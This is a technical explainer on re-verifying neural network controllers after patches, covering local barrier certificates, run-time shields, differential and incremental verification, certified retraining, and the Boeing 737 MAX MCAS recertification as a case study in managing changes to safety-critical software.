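The inequalities with α are stricter because one number must work for both crossings. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Kong, He and colleagues, 2013) allows a separate non-negative multiplier for each kind of switch. It also shows that a rule that the value may never rise can be too strict for a system that keeps returning to the same state.

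The good patch for the vehicle, u = 2, shows how strict the rule is. Let the vehicle start anywhere in [0, 0.1], and let B_new(x) = 0.1 − |x − 5|. Then B_new is a valid local certificate with λ' = 1.

| Point in the crossing | States | Certificate | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before entry | [3, 3.1] | B | −0.4 to −0.3 |
| Just after entry | [4, 4.1] | B_new | −0.9 to −0.8 |
| Just before exit | [4, 4.1] | B_new | −0.9 to −0.8 |
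| Just after exit | [6, 6.1] | B | −0.4 to −0.3 |

Entry requires α to be at least 0.5 and exit requires it to be at most 0.33, so no α satisfies both. But the values after exit are all negative, so the sign test succeeds. This agrees with the reachable sets, which proved this patch safe.

### Why the boundary check is not purely local

To apply either test, the owner has to know where the system can enter and leave the box. Lv and colleagues compute this by reachability analysis of the patched loop from the original starting states. The method therefore requires the computation that barrier certificates were meant to avoid.

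The original theorem by Prajna and Jadbabaie needs no reachable sets. It treats every state with a value of zero or below as one the system might visit. This is too cautious for the vehicle. The state 3.95 has a value of −0.35, so the old certificate accepts it, but the old action would move the vehicle from there to 4.95, inside the new obstacle. The vehicle never visits 3.95 from a start in [0, 0.1], but only a reachability computation can rule that state out.

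This global computation can take most of the time. For the second to fifth obstacles in Lv and colleagues' pendulum task, finding a local certificate took about 15 seconds, while computing and checking the crossings took about 70 seconds.

A second obstacle makes the boundary check harder. Lv and colleagues give it its own box and assume that the system never steps directly from one box to the other. They suggest treating obstacles that are close together as one larger obstacle. Their proof relies on the earlier check to cover entries into the first box, but that check covered only the entry states reachable before the second patch. The second patch may send the system into the first box at a new place, just as u = 2.5 brought the vehicle to 6.5. An owner should therefore recompute the crossings of every existing box after each new patch.

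### Finding the local certificate

Lv and colleagues try three stages in order, each of which may change more than the one before.

**Stage I** keeps an existing policy and certificate as a template. It stretches and shifts the new box onto the region where the template was valid, then recalculates only the last layer of the certificate network. As in the last-layer repair of ACAS Xu, the conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights that minimize the total violation of the conditions. The stage succeeds if that total is zero. Editing the certificate can't cause the side effects that come from editing a policy, because the certificate doesn't choose actions.

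**Stage II** also changes the policy. For each candidate policy, the linear program finds the certificate with the smallest total violation. The method then adjusts the policy's weights to reduce that violation, and repeats both steps until the violation reaches zero or time runs out.

Stage III trains a new policy and a new certificate for the box. It leaves every action outside the box unchanged, whereas the retraining methods had to protect successful starts throughout the state space.

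A certificate has to hold at every state, but the linear program can check its conditions only at finitely many grid points. Lv and colleagues add safety margins to account for the states in between. Suppose every state lies within η of a grid point, and the quantity that condition 3 requires to be at most zero changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. If that quantity is at most −3η at every grid point, it is at most zero everywhere. With η = 0.01, the program therefore requires it to be at most −0.03 at each grid point.

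The margin they use for condition 3 is

δ = W L_φ L_T (L_f(1 + L_π) + λ')η.

Here, W limits the total size of the certificate's last-layer weights. The constants L_φ, L_T, L_f and L_π limit how fast the certificate's earlier layers, the map between boxes, the dynamics and the policy can change, respectively. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar argument, checking a stricter condition at sample points close enough together to cover the whole set.

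A finer grid allows smaller margins but needs more points. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

The boundary check needs margins too. In the example where α could lie between 2.67 and 3, allowing for an error of 0.01 in each of the four bounds shrinks the range to between 2.79 and 2.92. With an error of 0.02, α would have to be at least 2.93 and at most 2.85, which is impossible, so a slightly coarser grid makes the check fail even though the system is the same.

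### Results on twenty obstacles

Lv and colleagues tested the method in simulation on Mountain Car, a pendulum and two problems from lecture notes on nonlinear control, which they call B1 and B2. They added five obstacles to each, one after another. The comparison method retrained the whole policy and certificate from scratch, with a limit of two hours.

| Task | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Stage that succeeded | Local repair, each later obstacle |
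|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | II | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | II | 11–54 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | III | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | III | 83–86 s |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases, with a median time of 29 seconds. Global retraining succeeded in only three. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was on average 17.3 times faster in those three cases (about 22 times for B1, 26 for B2 and 3.5 for Mountain Car). They also tried global retraining with learning rates 10 and 100 times higher, but every run timed out.

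The later obstacles were quicker because the method could reuse the certificate from the previous obstacle. On Mountain Car and the pendulum, stages I and II failed for every obstacle when the method used the original certificate as the template. An owner who expects only one new obstacle should therefore plan for the times in the third column of the table.

Some of the obstacles may have required no change of behaviour. On B1 and B2, stage I alone found a local certificate for the third, fourth and fifth obstacles, even when it started from the original certificate. If stage I also kept the original policy, as the description of the method implies, that policy already avoided these obstacles and lacked only a proof that it did.

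With all five obstacles added, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's. Lv and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per task and applied a penalty of 50 for each collision. Any loss must come from runs that enter a box, but an owner can't tell from the average which starting states now do worse.

All the proofs assume that the system knows where the obstacle is and that the model of its motion is accurate. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe set or the margins when the size of the errors in the obstacle's location and the motion model is known.

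### How large the box should be

By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so an obstacle at [2, 3] gets a box of [0, 5]. The box is five times as wide as the obstacle and, in two dimensions, has 25 times the area. To test other sizes, Lv and colleagues repeated the repair for the third obstacle in each task. The times below exclude the boundary check.

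| Box width (obstacle = 1) | B1 | B2 | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 4.2 | failed | failed | 8.2 s | 10.5 s |
| 5 (default) | 11.0 s | 8.9 s | 11.9 s | 14.5 s |
| 5.8 | 17.2 s | 12.5 s | 95.0 s | 159.8 s |
| 6.6 | 92.4 s | 95.4 s | 402.5 s (stage III only) | 862.6 s (stage III only) |

A small box probably fails because the patch can't act until the system is inside the box, and by then it may be too late to avoid the obstacle, as it was for the car that coasted one step too long. A large box contains more grid points where the certificate must satisfy its conditions. It also lets the patch change behaviour in more states, and it may not fit between the obstacle and the old unsafe set.

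Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it if the repair or the boundary check fails. This also suits an owner who wants to change as little as possible. The best size has to be found by trial, since a box 4.2 times as wide as the obstacle was large enough for two of the tasks but too small for the other two.

### Correcting actions at run time instead

An owner can also leave the policy alone and add a shield, a program that checks each proposed action while the system runs and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Lv and colleagues compared the two approaches over 200 runs for each number of obstacles. The repair times include the one-off time spent on every patch so far, and the shield times include all of its checks and interventions.

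| Task and obstacles | Repair: time | Repair: reward | Shield: time | Shield: reward | Shield: interventions | Shield: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, one | 67.9 s | 57.10 | 269.8 s | 56.14 | 622 | 100% |
| B1, two | 81.4 s | 55.37 | 413.6 s | 53.96 | 972 | 100% |
| B1, three | 95.7 s | 54.59 | 573.2 s | 51.30 | 1,354 | 97% |
| B2, one | 50.1 s | 95.11 | 102.0 s | 94.83 | 241 | 100% |
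| B2, two | 104.5 s | 94.89 | 116.2 s | 94.12 | 270 | 100% |
| B2, three | 115.4 s | 94.70 | 158.6 s | 93.05 | 389 | 99% |

All the repaired systems succeeded in every run. The rewards were close, especially on B2, so the main difference was in computing time. If the shield's computing time builds up evenly over runs, the repair takes less time in total after about 50 runs on B1 with one obstacle, but only after about 180 on B2 with two. If the obstacle disappears sooner, the shield takes less. Lv and colleagues claim an advantage for the repair only when changes are lasting and local.

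A shield can also protect the system while the owner prepares a patch. The first pendulum repair took more than 15 minutes, and without a shield the pendulum would have to stop or run unprotected during that time.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes another run-time arrangement, which pairs a main controller with a simpler baseline controller that has a barrier certificate. At each decision, a monitor checks whether the main controller could take the system outside the certified region before the next decision. If so, the baseline controller takes over. The safety proof depends on the monitor and the baseline controller, so the owner can patch the main controller without redoing the proof. A new obstacle still requires a new proof, because the baseline controller's certificate does not cover it.

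## Checking the patched network against the old one

Retraining may change the action in any state, so the owner can't limit the recheck to a box of states, as they could with a local certificate. The owner can still compute how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's, or use the old network's proof to reduce the computation needed for a new proof.

### Following the difference through both networks

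Two networks are ε-equivalent over a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the set. Bounding each network's output separately and comparing the ranges can overstate this difference, because the comparison ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose the old policy is u = 2 max(x, 0), the retrained one is u = 1.98 max(1.01x, 0), and x lies between −1 and 1. The old output ranges from 0 to 2 and the new one from 0 to 1.9998. From these ranges alone, the actions could differ by as much as 2.

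Differential verification bounds the difference itself, layer by layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it with the tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff. The difference starts at zero, since the inputs are the same. Suppose a node's weighted sum has weight w and bias b in the old network and w' and b' in the new one, and receives the values h and h'. The difference after the sum is

w(h − h') + (w − w')h' + (b − b').

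The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the effect of this layer's changed weights. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. If the node is on in both networks, the difference stays the same, and if it is off in both, the difference becomes zero. If it is on in only one, the new difference lies between zero and the old one.

In the example, the first-layer difference is −0.01x, which lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and stays in that range after the ReLU. The output difference is twice the difference after the ReLU, plus 0.02 times a value between 0 and 1.01, so it lies between −0.02 and 0.0402. This reduces the bound from 2 to about 0.04. The true maximum is 0.0002, because the two weight changes almost cancel when x is positive, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation.

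*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that can capture the difference between the two networks' outputs in many cases. VeryDiff stores each quantity as a weighted sum of the inputs plus some error terms, called a zonotope. It carries three zonotopes forward together, one for each network and one for the difference. If the bound is still too loose, VeryDiff splits the input set in half and tries again. Splitting the example at x = 0 leaves the node on throughout the positive half, where the computed difference is exactly 0.0002x.

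Separate zonotopes for the two networks would not be enough, because each ReLU that may be on or off adds an approximation error, and a separate analysis treats the errors in the two networks as unrelated. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two identical copies of a network. The separate analysis accumulates error and can't show that the copies agree, while the differential analysis gives a difference of exactly zero.

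VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence faster than its competitors, by a median of more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times in the ninth. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, it was a median of more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The advantage depends on how alike the networks are. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), which extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a polynomial approximation of it, reports that the bounds are tighter when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. Light fine-tuning usually preserves both, but a replacement trained from scratch probably wouldn't have similar weights.

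### When the network chooses an advisory

A small ε doesn't guarantee that the patched network will make the same decision as the old one if they pick the option with the best score, as ACAS Xu does. If the old network scores "weak left" at 0.502 and "weak right" at 0.500, changing each score by 0.002 can reverse the advice.

Top-1 equivalence requires both networks to pick the same option at every input, including inputs where the old network's top two scores are almost tied. If the difference bound allows the top option's lead to shrink at all, it can't rule out a change of choice at those inputs. Teuber and colleagues found that differential bounds did not help to prove top-1 equivalence, and they argue that no better method of computing the bounds would help.

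They therefore propose requiring the same choice only where the old network was confident. Confidence is the top choice's share after softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A confidence of at least 90% means the best score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If retraining moved no score by more than 1, the lead is still at least about 0.2, so the choice is the same. VeryDiff certified 327% more benchmark queries of this kind than α,β-CROWN.

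This leaves the near-ties without a guarantee, and an owner can't assume they are harmless. Two advisories with similar scores may still send an aircraft in opposite directions, making the new trajectory very different from the old one.

### From a small change of action to a change of trajectory

For a policy with continuous actions, the owner can propagate ε through the closed loop. Let s_t and s'_t be the states at step t of the old and new trajectories from the same start, and let e_t be the distance between them. The constant L_u bounds how far the next state moves per unit change in the action. The constant L bounds the distance between two states after one step of the old closed loop, per unit of distance between them before the step.

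The gap at the next step has two causes. At s'_t the new policy's action differs from the old policy's by at most ε, which moves the next state by at most L_u ε. Even if both trajectories followed the old policy for that step, they would start it e_t apart and end it at most L e_t apart. Adding the two gives

e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + L_u ε.

If e_0 = 0 and L ≠ 1, then e_t ≤ L_u ε (L^t − 1)/(L − 1). The table uses ε = 0.01 and L_u = 0.1.

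| Largest deviation after | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 50 steps | 0.00995 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.1 | 138 |

Suppose the old proof showed that every trajectory stays at least 0.05 away from the unsafe set. With L = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01, so the new policy is safe for the whole period the old proof covers. If L is 1.1 and ε is unchanged, we can guarantee safety for only 18 steps.

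Even when the bound is large, the system may drift less, because L describes the worst case at every step. Some stable systems have L above 1 in ordinary distance because an error in speed becomes an error in position before the controller removes both. Measuring distance differently, for example by giving speed more weight, can bring L below 1.

The constant L depends partly on how strongly the old policy reacts to a change of state. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds a closely related quantity. It tracks the difference between two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, layer by layer, as VeryDiff does for two networks on one input.

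The bound on the difference between the two networks' actions also has to hold at the states the new policy visits, some of which may lie outside the old reachable set. The owner therefore has to compare the networks over the old reachable set plus a border. With a border of 0.02, the argument holds indefinitely for L = 0.9. For L = 1.1, the trajectory may leave the bordered set at step 12, after which the comparison no longer guarantees that the actions are within 0.01 of each other.

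The action should change by more than ε inside the patch region R, so the comparison can cover only inputs outside R. After the system leaves R, the calculation restarts with e_0 equal to the distance d from the nearest state whose future the owner has already checked, which adds L^t d to the bound. If d = 0.1, the extra term after 50 steps is about 0.0005 for L = 0.9 but 11.7 for L = 1.1. The boundary claim is therefore much easier to establish in a system that corrects its own deviations (L < 1).

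Errors don't build up this way with a barrier certificate, because the owner rechecks the certificate's condition one step at a time and ε only has to fit within the slack at each state.

### Reusing the search for a proof

The deviation bound extends the old closed-loop result to a new network that behaves almost the same as the old one. An owner who only needs the new network to satisfy the old specification can verify it directly, and can use the old proof as a starting point.

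Many verifiers that can settle every question use branch and bound. They first bound the output over all permitted inputs. If the bound is too loose, they pick a node and treat its "on" and "off" states as separate cases, which removes the approximation error at that node. They keep splitting until they have proved every case or found a real counterexample. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases that needed no further splitting.

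*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its tool, IVAN, on a network with four ReLU nodes whose output must never fall below −14. The verifier's first attempt proves only that the output is at least −21. After four splits, it has proved the −14 bound for all five leaves. By then it has computed nine bounds, one for each leaf and one for each of the four cases it split.

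When the weights change, IVAN skips the failed attempts and starts from the five old leaves, so five bounds are enough. It also removes splits that contributed little the first time. In the example, it drops the first split. This leaves a tree with three leaves, and three bounds prove the property for the new network.

Reusing the old tree is safe because each node in the network is either on or off whatever the weights are, so the old leaves still cover every permitted input. IVAN computes a fresh bound for each leaf with the new weights and splits any leaf that fails. An unsuitable tree can waste time, but it can't lead to a false proof.

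The geometric mean speed-up was 3.8× on ACAS Xu and 2.4× on image classifiers, and the largest was 43×. Ugare and colleagues prove that the old leaves are sufficient if the weights change by less than a certain amount. For larger changes, they found the old and new trees were still similar, including after quantization, which rounds the weights to save computation. A repair intended to change behaviour might alter the tree more than rounding does.

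IVAN requires both networks to have the same architecture, which excludes a patch like REASSURE's that adds nodes. It also checks only one pass through the network, so it would not by itself shorten a closed-loop verification like the one that took 130 processor-hours for the underwater vehicle.

### Retraining with the certificate attached

The owner can also use the old proof during training. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to the network for each property it has been shown to satisfy. The certificate lists an interval for every neuron. If the values in one layer are within their intervals, the values in the next layer must be too, and the intervals at the output imply the property. Anyone can check the certificate one layer at a time without repeating the search for a proof.

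Their method then retrains the network in three steps:

1. It samples a few inputs to which the property applies, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, it adds a penalty when one of these inputs pushes a neuron outside its interval.
3. After training, it checks the certificate against the new weights. If the check fails, it tries to verify the property again. If that fails too, it adjusts the network's biases to restore the certificate.

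The ACAS Xu experiment used a property that forbids "clear of conflict" in certain encounters. Pham and Sun trained 45 networks and certified 42, then retrained those 42 on encounters that required the opposite advice.

| Retraining method | Networks that kept the property | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 37 of 42 | 89.3% |
| New data and 5 samples from the property | 41 of 42 | 89.5% |
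| New data and 20% of the original data | 42 of 42 | 90.8% |
| Full method | 42 of 42 | 89.4% |

On this task, replaying a fifth of the original data preserved as many properties as the full method and gave better accuracy. The advantage of the certificates was clearer on the CIFAR10 image classifier, where replay kept only 4 of the 25 certified properties and the full method kept all 25.

Only one ACAS Xu network needed the bias adjustment. At first no adjustment worked, because the changed weights made the range of outputs too wide to fit the old intervals. For example, one neuron needed a bias of at least −0.13 to stay above its lower limit and at most −1.14 to stay below its upper limit.

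However, the intervals were stricter than the property required. In the old certificate, the score for "weak right" always exceeded the score for "clear of conflict" by at least 0.288, which was enough to rule out the forbidden advice. That advice would still be ruled out if the first score went higher or the second went lower, so Pham and Sun widened the two intervals in those directions and found biases that restored the property. The network's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

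Certificates protect only the properties someone has specified. Pham and Sun retrained a digit classifier four times, adding two new digits each time. All 25 certificates, which concerned images of 0 and 1, still held afterwards. But the final network recognised none of the test images of the digits 2 to 7, for which it had neither certificates nor replayed data. With a fifth of the old data replayed, accuracy was at least 74.8% on every digit. The ACAS Xu experiment tracked only one of the ten published safety properties, so it doesn't show whether retraining broke any of the others.

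### Conclusions that depend on the old weights

IVAN and certified continual learning check everything again on the new network. Other methods save time by accepting part of an earlier proof without rechecking it, which is valid only if everything that part depends on is unchanged.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of on and off nodes that a verifier has already ruled out. Later searches skip those combinations, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. They prove this is sound when the new question concerns the same network and is narrower than the old one, for example by covering fewer inputs.

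Retraining breaks the first condition. Suppose one node is on when x > 0.6 and another when x < 0.5, so the two are never on together. If retraining moves the second threshold to 0.7, both are on when x is between 0.6 and 0.7. A verifier that still skipped this combination would miss those inputs and might certify a network that fails on them.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied another shortcut, also on unchanged networks. In each check, the verifier tests whether an image classifier would still give the right answer after small alterations to one image. The verifier stores a template, a set of values at a middle layer that it has already proved will lead to the right answer. If a later check produces only values inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

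An existing policy of always using one template at fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times faster when questions often matched the template. When they rarely matched, it made verification 1% to 14% slower, because the verifier spent time looking for matches and then usually had to do the full calculation anyway.

Das and colleagues trace much of the variation to nodes that may be on or off for the inputs in a question. A template has to allow for every such node in every question it covers, so if these nodes differ widely between questions, the template is usually too loose to prove anything. Their tool, FastCert, tests 200 sample questions first and uses templates only if they seem likely to save time. On average it was 1.13 times faster than the fixed policy.

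These results don't measure how much of a proof still holds after retraining, but the same trade-off applies to any attempt to reuse one. If storing and searching for templates adds 10% to the work and a match saves five of seven layers that take equal work, more than 14% of questions must match before the owner saves any work.

Templates would also remain valid after some patches. A template at layer 3 depends only on the layers after it, so its conclusion still holds after a patch that edits only the first three layers. A last-layer edit, like the one that repaired ACAS Xu, invalidates every template because they all depend on that layer. Das and colleagues cite earlier work that transforms templates to suit approximated versions of a network, but they did not test this.

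### Changing the proof together with the controller

When the patch changes the proof's premises, the owner can try to revise the proof to match. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) does this for controllers written as short programs. Each safety claim combines such a program with differential equations for the physical system, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. A verification-preserving model update takes a claim and the script that proves it, and produces a new claim with a new script.

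One example is a car that can either accelerate or coast. If its speed starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, because neither action reduces it. Suppose the owner adds braking at 5 m/s², with a new decision at least every 0.1 seconds. In the model, braking from 0.3 m/s could now bring the speed to −0.2 m/s, which violates the claim. The update must therefore allow braking only at 0.5 m/s or more and include a proof for the new action. The arguments for accelerating and coasting can stay the same, but the prover checks the complete new proof.

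The same approach can handle a wrong assumption about the environment. To allow for the car in front braking, engineers updating the repaired cruise controller would have to change the equations, probably tighten the set of permitted accelerations, and prove the new claim. They would then have to use a tool such as NCubeV to check a neural network controller against the new set.

Fulton and Platzer prepare several such models before the system enters service, in case the first is inaccurate. The controller discards a model when the observed motion contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. It therefore becomes less cautious as it discards models. The guarantee still requires one of the prepared models to be accurate.

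## Re-certifying airliner flight-control software: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

The safety argument for an airliner's flight controls consists of hazard assessments, laboratory and flight tests, manuals and pilot training. A patch may undermine any of these, and no theorem prover can recheck the whole argument in one run. The Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 use conventional controllers with rules written by engineers, not learned policies. The two cases are still relevant because official reports and directives show how manufacturers and regulators managed changes to safety-critical software, and what they missed.

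### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. According to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), this made the control column feel too light at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air steeply, as in tight turns and close to a stall. US rules require the pilot to feel more resistance in these conditions.

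Boeing met the rule with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was active only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and by less at high speed, where the same movement has a larger effect.

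MCAS was in effect a patch to the older Speed Trim System, which moves the stabilizer to keep the aircraft's speed stable. The patch was meant to act only in manual flight with the flaps up and a high angle of attack. But the software took the angle from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could switch MCAS on in ordinary flight.

MCAS could also push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots can move the stabilizer themselves with electric trim switches, and MCAS reset whenever a pilot released them. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's position. Suppose each command is the full 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trims all of it back each time, the error never exceeds 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trims back only 1 degree each time, the error is 2.5 degrees after one activation, 4 after two and 5.5 after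 three.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. According to the FAA, false data from a single sensor activated MCAS in both crashes. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair.

The first corrective measure was a revised pilot procedure, which the FAA ordered airlines to adopt in November 2018 while Boeing worked on the software. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the fault, although the crew on the next flight had not. Four months after the order, a second 737 MAX crashed and the FAA grounded the model.

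### The extension to low speed

Boeing originally added MCAS to the MAX for high-speed turns. During flight tests it found that the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable with Speed Trim alone, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the US, traced this change through successive revisions of the software requirements.

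In Revision C, the lookup table that sets the size of each MCAS command had only high-speed values. Revision D added values for low speeds, at which the stabilizer has to move further. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but Boeing never updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and concluded that the low-speed values needed no new assessment.

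DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for airborne software, sets out what a developer should do before changing approved software. The developer first reviews the system safety assessment in the light of the change, since a more serious hazard may call for more rigorous development. The next step is to find everything the change affects, by tracing the links between requirements, code and tests and by following data, control and timing through the program. The developer then verifies all of that again, including parts that nobody edited. This documented search is a change impact analysis. (The FAA reviewed the patched 737 software against the previous edition, DO-178B, which has much the same steps.)

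The MCAS table shows why the search has to begin with the hazards. The new values let MCAS move the stabilizer further, and in a different part of flight. But adding values to a table may not change any code, so someone who looked only at the program's structure might find little to recheck. The next table lists the places an impact analysis should have covered and what the Joint Authorities Technical Review found there.

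| Evidence the extension could affect | What the review team found |
|---|---|
| System safety assessment | Stopped at Revision C |
| Analysis of angle-of-attack sensor failures | Not updated after Boeing introduced MCAS |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | No description of the low-speed extension |
| Assumptions about how crews respond to a false sensor reading | Carried over from earlier aircraft without formal validation |
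| Human-factors tests | No test cases designed for MCAS |
| Flight crew manual | Description of MCAS removed from the draft |

Boeing did update the hazard assessments for Speed Trim and the flight control computer from the 737 NG versions, but the review team thought that Boeing had used them to document the finished design rather than to look for new hazards in it. Boeing had also considered repeated false activations and concluded that several were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft after each. This holds only if the pilot trims back the full 2.5 degrees each time, since a pilot who trims back only 1 degree starts the next activation with the aircraft still out of trim.

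### The sensor that nobody had changed

Under the certification rules for modified aircraft, Boeing had to reassess each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the review did not cover them. But MCAS changed what happened when a sensor failed. Similarly, the bad patch for the vehicle on a line made its unchanged action at 6.5 dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rules also cover areas that affect the change.

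Boeing also inherited the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a false activation. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer moves about 1.1 degrees in that time, which should be easy to overcome. A full command of 2.5 degrees takes just over nine seconds. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the review team found no studies to support it. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots were expecting.

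Boeing's probability calculation also made the hazard look rarer. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. To reach that figure, it multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope. This allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of one in ten thousand. The calculation is sound only if the fault does no serious harm in the rest of the envelope. The review team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight-test cases, which it did not think was meant for this purpose.

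### How the change reached the regulator

The FAA learned about MCAS in pieces. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of older ones, which scattered the description of MCAS among them, and separate groups at the FAA received separate briefings. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered it new because it used the stabilizer to change the feel of the column. The team believed that if FAA staff had known the full details, they would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface the pilot moves with the column.

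The FAA had also delegated much of the work. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later passed them to Boeing's in-house certification unit. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Because MCAS had been removed from the draft flight crew manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what training it required.

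The US transportation department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2021, finding that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AIN, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* adds that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments and that the agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Some of the wording used to describe MCAS may have been deliberate. In a letter to the inspector general, Representatives DeFazio and Larsen quote an instruction to keep a presentation to the European regulator "consistent with intent that MCAS is an addition to Speed Trim".

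### Major and minor changes

US rules class a change to an approved aircraft design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method agreed with the FAA, without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, the FAA has to determine that the changed areas comply with the rules.

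The classification therefore determines how much outside scrutiny a patch receives, and its reliability depends on the impact analysis behind it. The size of the edit is a poor guide to its effect, because a few new numbers in a table may change the operating characteristics of the whole aircraft. The low-speed extension came before the FAA certified the MAX, so it was not a separate change to an approved design.

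A "substantial" change to an aircraft needs a new type certificate, the basic approval of its design, and a "significant" one generally has to meet the latest regulations. The FAA judged the MCAS redesign to be neither, so Boeing had to show that the redesign met the existing requirements for the MAX.

### Two sensors, one activation and a limit

The redesigned software compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

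A filter handles smaller disagreements. At each step, it outputs the median of the left reading, the right reading and its previous output. If the sensors read 4 and 9 degrees and the previous output was 4, the new output is 4. If the readings then rise to 10 and 15, the output becomes 10. The output can rise only when both readings are above it, so one sensor that reads a few degrees high can't trigger MCAS by itself. When the readings fall, the output follows the higher one, so the same faulty sensor could delay the end of an activation.

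If the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, MCAS still operates using the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure in the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause at most one MCAS command.

The second change allows MCAS only one activation per period of high angle of attack. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets MCAS. If the pilot trims during an activation, MCAS pauses and may then continue, but its total command can't exceed the amount set for one activation, which is at most 2.5 degrees. MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold.

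The third change limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The software records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates, and disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight if the stabilizer moves too far from that position. Boeing set the limit so that a pilot can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The other two changes are expected to keep the stabilizer within this limit.

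### How the FAA re-certified the aircraft

The FAA made every compliance decision on the MCAS redesign itself this time. Boeing still produced most of the evidence, including more than 4,000 hours of flight and simulator testing, though another passage in the FAA's summary describes all 4,000 hours as flight testing. The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on the review and about 50 hours on its own flight or simulator tests.

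The inside claim was that a false sensor reading would no longer endanger the aircraft. Boeing analysed how each system could fail, then wrote a single safety analysis for all of Speed Trim, including MCAS and the systems connected to it. This let the FAA trace a failure through one document, which it could not do during the original certification. The FAA found no other single failure that could lead to catastrophe, and none that required immediate action or exceptional skill from the pilots. This conclusion depends on the analysts having thought of every failure.

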